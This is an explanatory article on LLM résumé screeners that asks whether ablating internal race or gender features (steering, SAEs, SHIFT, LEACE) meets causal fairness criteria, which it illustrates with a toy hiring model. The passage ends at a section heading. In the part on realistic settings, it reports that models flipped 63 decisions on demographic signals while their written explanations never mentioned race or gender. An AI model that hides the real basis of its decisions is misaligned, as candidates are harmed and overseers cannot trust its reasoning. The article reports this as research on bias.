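# Does deleting an internal feature make a model fair? Feature ablation judged by causal fairness criteria

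## Biased decisions, internal features and causal questions

Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, now screen job applications for employers. A typical screener takes a job posting and a résumé and returns a score, or a yes or no on whether to interview the candidate. Sometimes changing only the name on the résumé changes the answer. One proposed repair is for engineers to find the signal inside the model that tracks race or gender and delete it. Race and gender are protected attributes, meaning that law or ethics restricts basing decisions on them. Whether deleting the signal makes the model fair depends on the definition of fairness. The most demanding definitions are causal, which means they concern what a person's race or gender brings about and through which pathways.

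Researchers look for bias with a name-swap test, in which they change only the name, or another explicit demographic signal, and compare the decisions. The method comes from labor economics. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that invented résumés with distinctively white names drew 50 percent more callbacks from employers in Boston and Chicago than résumés with distinctively Black names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a similar test on fourteen language models, with 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, advanced white-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-named ones, compared with a 1.6-point gap in a recent field experiment on large American firms. The other thirteen models, all from 2024 or later, showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in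 favor of Black names. However, a large experiment reviewed in *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found lower scores for Black men's names at comparable qualifications. Because the direction of the bias varies across models and studies, an engineer cannot correct it by adding a fixed number of points to one group's scores.

Telling a model to ignore race works in plain test settings but can fail in realistic ones. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried four anti-bias instructions in plain settings and found almost no gap in interview rates. They then kept the instructions and added details that a real employer would supply, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, in favor of Black and female candidates. In one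 experiment, the demographic signal flipped the decision on 63 résumés, and none of the models' written explanations mentioned race or gender. Removing names is not sufficient either, because a line about an alumni network at Morehouse College, a historically Black college, also shifted decisions.

An internal edit is appealing because an instruction has to work for every combination of posting, prompt and résumé, whereas deleting a single internal signal for race might work for all of them. Karvonen and Marks built their edit from a separate set of synthetic texts, and it still brought the gaps on real résumés below 2.5 points. However, the edits that Nguyen and Tan built for university admissions carried over only partly to other settings, and they concluded in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) that race representations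 are specific to the decision task.

### Activations and internal features

A language model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation. It splits text into short pieces called tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" to mean a single entry in one of these lists. Training determines the calculation, and no engineer decides what a given neuron stands for, so researchers afterwards search the activations for patterns that rise and fall with something recognizable.

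The pattern is often a direction, meaning a fixed set of weights, one for each neuron. Suppose that at some layer a résumé produces the activations 2, 1 and −1 (a real model has thousands), and that the weights for race are 0.6, 0 and −0.8. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2. If this sum is high for one group's résumés and low for another's, the network represents race along that direction, which doesn't imply that it holds an opinion. An internal feature can be a direction, a single neuron, or a unit in a "dictionary" that researchers train separately to break activations into simpler parts. Ablation replaces the feature's value with a constant while the model runs. In the example, it might set the sum to 0 for every résumé.

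In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) wrote one set of sentences in an expert's voice and another in a novice's, averaged the activations for each set, and took the difference as a direction for competence. They then pushed activations along this direction while models judged 111 résumés for an IT job. Google's small Gemma-2-2B model answered yes for 49.6 percent of candidates without intervention, 74.6 percent after an upward push and 24.8 percent after a downward push, which shows that the direction affects decisions. In a separate question-answering task, stating the user's race, gender or income also changed the competence value, sometimes where the answers showed no difference. A test of outputs alone can therefore miss a demographic association inside a model. For race and gender, however, the differences were significant only within particular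 occupations, not on average across all twenty.

Finding a feature does not establish that the model uses it. A researcher may be able to decode gender from the activations even though no later computation depends on that information. Testing whether the model uses the feature requires a causal experiment, in which one changes the feature and checks whether the decision changes.

### Causal graphs

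A causal graph is a diagram of what influences what. Its points are variables, such as a candidate's schooling or an interview decision, and an arrow from schooling to the decision means that schooling directly affects the decision. Each variable has a rule that computes its value from its direct causes and from unrecorded background factors.

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with graduate admissions at Berkeley. In the fall of 1973 the university admitted about 44.3 percent of the men who applied and 34.6 percent of the women. Individual departments admitted men and women at roughly equal rates, but a larger share of the women had applied to the most selective departments. Choice of department is a mediator here, meaning a variable through which a cause has its effect. Gender affected the choice of department, which affected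 admission. The graph shows where the gap arose but not whether it was unfair. The statisticians who analyzed the figures pointed to the socialization and education that steer women toward crowded fields, and someone who objects to that steering will also object to gender affecting admission through choice of department.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the rule that normally determines X with the fixed value x and leaves every other rule unchanged. The change spreads along the arrows leading out of X. This differs from observing people for whom X happens to equal x. For example, graduates of an expensive college may get more interviews because wealthy parents paid for both the college and the unpaid internships. If a lottery assigned students to colleges, parental wealth would no longer explain a difference in interviews between colleges.

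A counterfactual is a claim about one particular case, such as that this candidate would have got the interview had she been white. Evaluating it takes three steps. The first is to infer her background factors, such as luck, effort and family circumstances, from her actual record. The second is to change her race in the graph while holding those factors fixed. The third is to recompute everything downstream, including her schooling, her work history and the decision. The first step is the least secure. Loftus and colleagues explain that two sets of rules can predict the same result for every possible experiment and still imply different answers about what would have happened to a given person. Data alone cannot show which set is right, so a counterfactual claim about a candidate always rests partly on assumption.

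### The graph of society and the graph of the network

In hiring, the causal graph most people care about describes society. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) draw one in which a protected attribute affects education and work experience, which are relevant to the job, as well as name and address, which are proxies (variables that can stand in for the attribute because they correlate with it). All of these feed into the score. To preserve the natural links between the variables, they generated about 60,900 résumés from American population statistics. An ordinary name-swap test breaks those links because it attaches a new name to the same life history.

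Yu and colleagues then estimated how much of the attribute's effect on the score went through the recorded mediators. In 49 of 80 cases in which the résumé did not state the attribute, part of the effect bypassed those mediators. They take this as a sign that models infer the attribute from clues such as names and use it directly. If a model receives only a résumé, any such influence must come through details of the text that the recorded variables are too coarse to capture.

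"Changing race" in such a graph is a disputed idea. As Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, if race is a social construction, then names, schooling and employment partly make up race, and nobody can change race while holding all of them fixed. A degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, means something different on a white candidate's résumé. Some theorists therefore replace race in the graph with the employer's perception of it, or with signals of it. Others treat race as a bundle of components and study them one at a time. Mossé and colleagues keep race as a cause but treat it as a summary of those lower-level attributes, so changing race always means changing some of them. The choice of attributes is then an explicit assumption that critics can challenge.

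The choice of which effect of race to measure can change a finding. Leavitt (2026) shows in *Which Effect of Race?* that one randomized experiment can yield many such effects. They range from the effect of changing race with everything else held equal, as in a name swap, to the effect of changing race along with the traits that go with it in society. In data from an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, Hispanic voters showed no detectable preference for a Hispanic candidate when all else was held equal, but a clear preference when the associated traits also varied. Statistics cannot determine which effect is the right one to study. A name-swap test on a hiring model likewise measures only one of several effects of race.

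The network has its own causal graph. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats the input text as the outside circumstances, the activations and the output as the variables, and the steps of the calculation as the arrows. Ablation is then an intervention in the strict sense, because it replaces the rule for one activation with a constant and lets the rest of the calculation run.

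Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, had already used this approach on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After the words "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 0.03 and "she" about 0.22, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13. To find which neurons mediated this effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence, set chosen neurons to the values that "man" would have produced, and checked whether the ratio changed.

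Engineers know this graph completely and can run any counterfactual in it as often as they like, which nobody can do with a candidate's life. It is tempting to let the easy experiment stand in for the hard one. But McGrath and colleagues state that they are not claiming that networks form causal models of their training data. An internal race feature is something the network computes from a résumé. The person's race did its work earlier, and the two graphs meet at the text:

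race → schooling, work history, name → résumé → activations → score

Ablation acts on the right-hand end of this chain, where it cuts the routes from résumé to score that pass through the deleted feature. It doesn't change the candidate's schooling or the sentences that describe it.

In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) write both activation replacement and the goal of fairness as do-operations, the first on the network and the second on the sensitive attribute. They connect the two by finding activations that represent the attribute, but this connection is an assumption. They treat it with some care in their experiments, constructing two sets of altered records before changing any activations. In one set they flip only the attribute, and in the other they also have a language model pick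 out and revise details that the attribute may have affected.

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) deliberately keep the stages separate. To change a candidate's gender, they first recompute education and work experience from an explicit graph. A language model then writes a new personal statement from the new values, and the model under test reads the result. Using descriptions of medical symptoms, they also tested whether erasing a concept from a model's activations predicts what happens when the concept changes in the world. Erasure predicted this poorly, with an error of 0.65, where 0 is perfect. The best method, which looked up a similar text that already had the changed value, had an error of 0.36. The test did not include résumés, and it does not show how much of erasure's error comes from skipping downstream consequences.

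Causal fairness criteria are defined on a causal graph of society. One such criterion, counterfactual fairness, requires that the decision for a person stay the same in a world where their protected attribute was different. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) describes how to construct that world by setting the attribute to its new value and updating everything that depends on it. Suppose a Black candidate has three years of experience but would have had five had she been white. A name-swap test compares two résumés that both list three years. Counterfactual fairness compares the résumé with three years to the one with five, and deleting the race feature gives no reason to expect the model to score those two alike. Other criteria allow gaps that arise through job qualifications, and American law on disparate impact, unjustified harm from a practice that is neutral on its face, makes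 a similar allowance. The same edited model could therefore meet one criterion and fail another, or meet none.

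## How a feature is found and removed

To delete a race or gender feature, engineers must first locate it and then choose a value to put in its place. Several methods exist for each step, with different guarantees.

### Finding the feature

The simplest method is the difference of averages with which Fuentes and Mueller found their competence direction. For race, the two sets of texts could be applications under white-sounding and Black-sounding names. If the average activations at a chosen layer are μ₁ for one set and μ₀ for the other, the feature is the direction

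δ = μ₁ − μ₀

which they usually rescale to length 1. The weakness of this method is that δ picks up anything that differs on average between the two sets. If the texts about women also mention hospitals more often, the direction will partly track hospitals. Karvonen and Marks used synthetic texts partly to avoid this. They also divided each entry of δ by that neuron's standard deviation before rescaling. This gives less weight to neurons with large swings, and it reduced the harm to the general abilities of Google's Gemma-3 models.

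Distributed Alignment Search, a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, looks directly for the part of the activations that carries the attribute's effect on the answer. Nguyen and Tan used it for their admissions edits. It needs pairs of prompts, along with a rule for what the answer to one prompt should become if it had the other's race. The search starts with a few perpendicular directions, which form the columns of a matrix U. For each pair, it takes the activations h from one prompt and swaps in the other prompt's activations g, but only along those directions:

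h′ = h + UUᵀ(g − h)

The model then finishes its calculation, and the search adjusts U in small steps until the answers match the rule as often as possible. A good match shows that these directions influence the answer in the expected way on prompts like the training pairs. It does not guarantee that they do so on other prompts, which is consistent with how poorly Nguyen and Tan's edits transferred.

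A third approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

h = f₁(h)v₁ + f₂(h)v₂ + … + b + ε(h)

Each v is a fixed direction of length 1, and each f is a nonnegative number that measures how active its dictionary unit is. The term b is the same for every text, and ε(h) is the part of h that the dictionary fails to reproduce. Training favors a small ε and few active units. It requires no labels for race or gender, so someone has to pick out the relevant units afterwards.

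One way is to choose by correlation, taking the units whose activity best tracks the attribute across many texts. The alternative is attribution, which estimates how much the output would change if a unit were off. If m is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of "yes", the effect of a unit a on a text x is

m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

Rerunning the model for every unit would be slow, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effect as the slope of m with respect to a, multiplied by the change in a. A single backward pass gives the slopes for many units at once. Because this estimate is too small in the earliest layers, they average the slope over ten points between the unit's actual value and zero. The two rules can give different results, since a unit may track gender closely without affecting the decision, and a unit may strongly affect the decision because it detects programming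 experience.

### Human judgment of units

Correlation and attribution both fail to separate two things that always occur together. Marks and colleagues built such a case from short professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could score perfectly by detecting gender alone. Group means can't separate gender from profession in this set, because the difference between the men's and women's averages is the same vector as the difference between the professors' and nurses', and erasing one would erase the other.

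Their procedure, called SHIFT, relies on a person to tell the two apart. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of each of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and used attribution to list the dictionary units behind its answers, 67 for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. They then looked at the texts that most strongly activated each unit and judged whether it was relevant to identifying a profession. They set the irrelevant units to zero, 55 in Pythia and 43 in Gemma. Many of these promoted female-associated language in women's biographies. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same lopsided training set.

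The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, "gender" is the percentage of cases in which the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50 means its answers were unrelated to gender. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Gemma: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: worst group |
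| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random units removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

Retraining is the most informative step, because the retrained classifiers hardly used gender even though it still predicted the labels in the training set. They came close to classifiers trained on balanced data. Marks and colleagues also tried removing the units with the largest measured effect on gender predictions, which requires balanced labels. This worked no better for Pythia and only slightly better for Gemma, so the units people had chosen were nearly the best available.

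SHIFT removed most of the units that the classifiers relied on. It worked partly because professors and nurses are so different that the text contains plenty of other evidence of a person's profession. SHIFT also leaves ε unchanged, including any gender information in it. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that different people might label the units differently. Agreement would be harder in hiring. For example, a unit for career breaks correlates with gender, and employers disagree about whether a career break is relevant to a job.

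### Replacing the feature with a constant

Once engineers have a direction u of length 1, they can set every résumé's value along it to the same constant c:

h′ = h − (h·u − c)u

Here h·u is the weighted sum from the earlier example, in which the activations 2, 1 and −1 and the weights 0.6, 0 and −0.8 gave a value of 2. The formula subtracts the feature's current value and adds c back in. With c = 0, this is zero ablation, and for a direction it is the same thing as an orthogonal projection, which flattens the activations onto the space perpendicular to u. With c equal to the average value over all texts, it is mean ablation. Affine editing, which Karvonen and Marks used, sets c to the midpoint between the two groups' averages:

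c = ½(μ₁·u + μ₀·u)

Suppose the feature averages 4 in one group and 1 in the other, and three quarters of the résumés come from the first group. The three edits then produce different activations for the same résumé.

| Edit | Constant c | Edited activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.6 |
| Mean ablation | 3.25 | 2.75, 1, −2 |
| Midpoint | 2.5 | 2.3, 1, −1.4 |

The mean depends on the mix of applicants, so it would be lower in a pool with more people from the second group. The midpoint between the two group averages changes only if those averages change. Zero lies outside the range between the averages, so using it may give later layers activations unlike any in training.

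Engineers remove single units the same way. For a neuron, they overwrite its value with c. For a dictionary unit, they subtract (f(h) − c)v from the activations and leave the rest, including ε, unchanged. Zero is a more natural choice of c for dictionary units, because most of them are inactive on most texts.

All of these edits give the feature the same value for everyone, but other combinations of neurons may still carry information about race. If u points along δ, the edit also makes the two groups' average activations equal. Karvonen and Marks's direction generally does not point along δ, because they rescaled each neuron separately. For example, if δ is (3, 4) and the neurons' standard deviations are 1 and 2, their direction is proportional to (3, 2), and removing it leaves part of the difference between the groups' averages.

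### LEACE and linear guardedness

Concept erasure has the stricter aim of preventing every predictor in a chosen class from predicting the attribute. For linear predictors, which compute a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, the goal is linear guardedness, meaning that no linear predictor guesses the attribute better than a constant guess. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear guardedness holds exactly when every group has the same average activations.

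One half of the proof shows that if every group has the same average activations, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. A linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average activations. Under any convex measure of error (the usual ones are convex), spreading the outputs around that average cannot reduce the error. The predictor therefore does no better than it would if everyone in a group had the group's average activations. When those averages are equal across groups, everyone would get the same output, which is a constant guess. Having equal group averages is equivalent to every neuron having zero covariance with the group label, and also to every linear score having the same average in every group.

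Many edits achieve equal averages, including an orthogonal projection along δ. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, as measured by average squared distance. Its formula is

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

where μ is the overall average. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and are uncorrelated. P then isolates the part that covaries with the group label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes that part from the original activations. With two groups and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, which records how the neurons vary together, the formula reduces to

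h′ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

The fraction estimates how strongly this résumé's activations are associated with one group, after adjusting for correlations among the neurons. LEACE multiplies δ by this fraction and subtracts the result from the activations.

A two-neuron example from Belrose and colleagues shows why correlations between neurons matter. The first neuron is 1 or −1 at random, independently of the group. The second is the sum of the first neuron and the group label, which is also 1 or −1. An orthogonal projection erases the group label by setting the second neuron to 0, for an average squared change of 2. LEACE erases it by setting the second neuron to the value of the first, which keeps the part that is unrelated to the group and reduces the average squared change to 1.

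Engineers need group labels to fit the formula but not to apply it to new résumés. A variant called Oracle LEACE makes an even smaller change by subtracting the difference between a person's group average and the overall average. To use it, an employer would have to record each candidate's race and feed it into the edit.

The guarantee is exact for the population the engineers fitted the formula on, at the layer where they apply it. It concerns average scores, so decisions can still be unequal. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0, while half of the other group scores 1 and half scores −1. The averages are equal, but a cutoff of 0.5 passes half of the second group and nobody in the first.

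The guarantee also does not hold within subgroups. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the final-layer activations of BERT, an older Google language model, and used the edited activations to predict people's professions from their biographies. For each profession, they measured how often the classifier correctly identified the women and the men in it. The typical gap between the two rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while overall accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158. This can happen because LEACE equalizes the average activations for all women and all men, but not for women and men within a profession such as nursing.

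Later layers of a network are nonlinear, so they may still recover information that a linear predictor cannot. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear predictor without destroying useful information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. They offer a way to apply LEACE at every layer, one layer at a time. An edit at one layer changes the activations that reach the next, so they fit and apply LEACE at the first layer, then use the edited activations to fit it at the second.

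### What an ablation measures

Researchers use ablation both to remove a feature and to measure its influence. The approach grew out of causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues brought from statistics to language models. They explain it with an example from Judea Pearl. A drug acts on a disease directly, but it also has a side effect that leads patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug's total effect therefore has a direct part and an indirect part that passes through the aspirin.

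In their experiment on GPT-2, the word "nurse" or "man" plays the part of the drug and a set of neurons plays the part of the aspirin. Let y(text, neurons) be the probability of "he" divided by that of "she", where the second entry gives the word that supplied the neurons' values. The effects are

total effect = y(man, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man, nurse) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

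indirect effect = y(nurse, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

The total effect in this example was about 92.6. Across 2,873 sentences about professions, roughly 4 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 small were enough to match the indirect effect of all the neurons together.

In the indirect effect, the neurons take the values they would have had under a specific alternative text. An ablation sets them to the same constant c for every text, so its effect is m(x | do(a = c)) − m(x). This is the effect of moving one component from its actual value to c, and it can only be interpreted relative to c. If c equals the component's actual value on a résumé, the measured effect is zero no matter how much the model depends on the component.

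The choice of c also determines how the edited model treats people. For example, a screener might multiply years of experience by the race feature, which is 4 for one group and 1 for the other. Two candidates with three years of experience, one from each group, would score 12 and 3. Setting the feature to 4 gives both of them 12, and setting it to 1 gives both 3, so either choice extends one group's treatment to everyone. Setting it to 0 also closes the gap, but everyone then scores 0 whatever their experience, so the screener can no longer distinguish between candidates.

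In preliminary tests by Karvonen and Marks, zero ablation worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral models but left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Editing to the midpoint instead avoided this problem. Vig and colleagues found that the location of the important neurons depended on which words they compared. When they replaced professions with "man" or "woman", the effect was concentrated in the embedding layer and the first hidden layer. When they used "person", it spread across all the layers. These results are not directly comparable, because they also switched the outcome from "he" or "she" to "they" when they used "person".

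A crude edit can make a concept look more important than it is. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte when they used LEACE. It rose to 3.24, worse than guessing each token from its overall frequency, when they used an orthogonal projection that ignored correlations and did not preserve the average. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Some of the damage from the cruder edit therefore came from removing useful information along with the parts of speech.

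### Whether one neuron carries one concept

A single neuron would be the simplest thing to delete, since it requires neither a dictionary nor a fitted direction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the running total that passes from layer to layer. Setting the neuron to zero removes that contribution.

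Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Marks and colleagues tried SHIFT with neurons and gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used balanced labels to pick and remove the neurons that mattered most for gender, Pythia's answers still matched gender 73.2 percent of the time. Those neurons were also useful for identifying professions.

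Work from late 2026 challenges that picture. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and notes that the figures depend on what counts as one job and how much weight to give weak activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) found that most neurons in a related model have either a single role or one that dominates causally, though some mix several. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) had already reported that neurons describe a model's behavior as sparsely as dictionary units do.

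These findings do not directly contradict those of Marks and colleagues, who counted any single entry in a list of activations as a neuron. The newer studies examine only the hidden units in each layer's multilayer perceptron.

The effect of deleting a neuron depends on what it contributes when it fires. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. But the same neuron can still serve different purposes on different occasions. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so deleting it to fix one answer could spoil the other.

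Even when a neuron has only one job, other neurons usually do it too. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly intact. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Neither study tested race or gender in hiring. But a model can infer race from a name, a college or an alumni network, and if different neurons handle those clues, deleting the neurons for one clue will leave the others in place.

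## The causal fairness criteria, on one hiring example

A résumé can reveal race through details that are more or less relevant to the job. A name doesn't affect how well someone will work, but experience does, even if race has affected how much of it they could get. Causal fairness criteria differ mainly in which routes from race to decision they forbid, and a small numerical example can show the differences.

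### The example

The example is invented, and its numbers come from no study. Race, A, is 1 for white candidates and 0 for Black candidates, and each group makes up half of the applicants. Race affects three things that the screener uses:

Q = 0.5A + U

P = A + V

F = A

Q is the candidate's job qualification. P is involvement in a social club that is unrelated to the job but attracts mostly white members, which makes it a proxy for race. F is the screener's internal feature for race, inferred from the name, and for simplicity it always equals A. U and V stand for everything else that affects qualification and club involvement, respectively. They are independent of race and of each other, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

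The screener combines the three into a score:

S = Q + 0.4P + 0.6F

The equations for Q and P describe society, and the equation for S describes the network. The equation for F spans the two, since race influences the name and the network then infers race from it. Substituting the first three equations into the last gives

S = 1.5A + U + 0.4V

Being white rather than Black therefore raises a candidate's score by 1.5, which is about 1.4 standard deviations of the scores within a group. This effect is the sum of 0.6 through the name, 0.4 through the club and 0.5 through qualification. If qualification counts as an admissible path, the inadmissible effect is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0.

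A Black candidate has a qualification of 0.8 and a club involvement of 0.5. If her race were different, her score would depend on how much of her record changed with it.

| What changes | Q | P | F | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Name only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Name and club | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Everything that race affects | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

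### No direct effect

The narrowest criterion forbids only a direct effect of race, meaning one that bypasses the recorded mediators. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) connect it to a 1996 ruling by an American appeals court, which asked whether the employer would have acted the same way "had the employee been of a different race" and everything else had been the same. Nabi and Shpitser interpret the first condition as changing A and the second as keeping the job-related characteristics at the values they have under the person's actual race.

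Let M stand for the mediators, Q and P together, and let S(a, M(a′)) be the score of someone whose race is a but whose mediators take the values they would have had under race a′. The natural direct effect is

E[S(1, M(0))] − E[S(0, M(0))]

where E is the average over candidates. The criterion requires this to be zero. In the example it is 0.6, the gain from changing the name feature alone. Strictly speaking, the name is also a step between race and the score, but Nabi and Shpitser treat it as a stand-in for race itself, which is also the logic of a name-swap test.

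A controlled direct effect, by contrast, sets the mediators to the same chosen values for everyone. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) explains it with the Berkeley admissions case, comparing admissions if every applicant had to apply to the math department and all reported being male with admissions if all reported being female. In the hiring example, both versions of the direct effect equal 0.6, because the name adds the same amount at every level of qualification. If the screener instead multiplied qualification by the name feature, the controlled effect would be 1 with Q set to 1 and 3 with Q set to 3, so the analyst would have to specify which level they meant.

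This criterion is the easiest to test, but it is permissive. An employer could satisfy it by ignoring names and giving more weight to the club.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, forbid the whole effect of race, including the part that runs through qualification. For a person with recorded characteristics x and attribute a, they require that

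Pr(S(a) = s | X = x, A = a) = Pr(S(a′) = s | X = x, A = a)

for every score s and every other possible value a′ of the attribute. S(a′) is the score she would have received had her attribute been a′, after recomputing everything that depends on it. Both sides condition on the same facts about her, so the formula compares her with herself in another world and not with some other candidate who has a similar record. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) paraphrases the criterion as changing the attribute with all other attributes equal, which describes a name-swap test better than it describes this definition. The Black candidate above would have scored 2.5 instead of 1.0, so the screener violates the criterion by 1.5.

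Kusner and colleagues chose so strict a definition for several reasons. One is that a criterion based on averages can miss discrimination that cancels out. If a screener discriminated strongly against half of the candidates because of their race and strongly in favor of the other half, the average effect could be zero. Another is that the outcome a model predicts may already reflect discrimination. In their loan example, race affects whether a prejudiced employer hires someone, and employment affects whether that person repays. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would still violate counterfactual fairness.

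A model can be unfair even if it ignores race. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car color will overcharge that group. In a linear model, adding race fixes the problem, because the insurer can then subtract the part of the preference for red cars that comes from race, leaving a measure of aggressive driving.

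The same reasoning gives a recipe. A score is counterfactually fair if it depends only on things that the attribute does not affect. In the hiring example race affects Q, P and F, which leaves only U and V. An employer who knew the equations could recover U as Q − 0.5A and V as P − A, and then use the score

U + 0.4V = Q + 0.4P − 0.9A

This score is counterfactually fair, but race still has a direct effect on it because the screener subtracts 0.9 from every white candidate's score. A screener can therefore meet counterfactual fairness, the strictest criterion, and still fail the narrowest one, which forbids only direct effects.

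In practice nobody knows the equations, so Kusner and colleagues assumed some and measured how much accuracy this lost. They used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools to predict first-year grades. They believed that race and sex affected college grades and admission test scores, so their two fair models could not use those grades or scores directly. One model inferred a hidden variable called knowledge, which they assumed to be independent of race and sex. The other used only the part of each score that race and sex could not predict. The typical prediction errors were 0.929 and 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. The fair models' errors were about 5 to 6 percent larger than the full model's. This may overstate the loss, because the researchers' assumptions imply that the first-year grades used to measure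 accuracy were biased too.

### Unresolved discrimination and proxy discrimination

Employers cannot change a candidate's race, but they can remove a name from a résumé. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) therefore separates race from its proxies and defines a criterion for each. Both criteria depend on labeling variables in the graph. The paper defines a resolving variable as one that race influences in a way people accept as nondiscriminatory, and a proxy as an observable stand-in for race that should not affect the decision.

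A score exhibits unresolved discrimination if some path of arrows leads from race to the score without passing through a resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the skeptic's view, because it treats every path as suspect until a resolving variable justifies it. If qualification is the resolving variable in the hiring example, the screener fails because the paths through the club and the name bypass it. The definition gives only a yes or a no, but their procedure for removing such discrimination also measures its size. The procedure replaces Q with random values unrelated to race and checks whether the score still responds to A. In this example, the score still changes by 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0.

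Proxy discrimination reflects what they call the benevolent view, which accepts every path except those through a proxy. A score is free of it if

Pr(S | do(P = p)) = Pr(S | do(P = p′))

for all values p and p′. In words, setting the proxy to a different value must not change the distribution of scores. The screener fails for the club, because each unit of club involvement adds 0.4 to the score, and it fails for the name, which adds 0.6.

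Kilbertus and colleagues define proxy discrimination by an intervention because leaving out the proxy does not always remove its effect. Suppose that each unit of club involvement also raised measured qualification by 0.2, perhaps because members share interview questions. If the screener dropped P, each unit of involvement would still raise the score by 0.2 through Q. To remove that effect, the screener would have to include P with a weight of −0.2, so that the two effects cancel. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that leaving out the proxy is sufficient when no proxy affects any other input, as in the original example.

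The skeptic and the benevolent observer disagree about variables that nobody has labeled. If the screener penalized long commutes, and race affected commuting distance through housing, the skeptic would find unresolved discrimination, but the benevolent observer would object only if someone had declared commuting distance a proxy.

### Path-specific fairness

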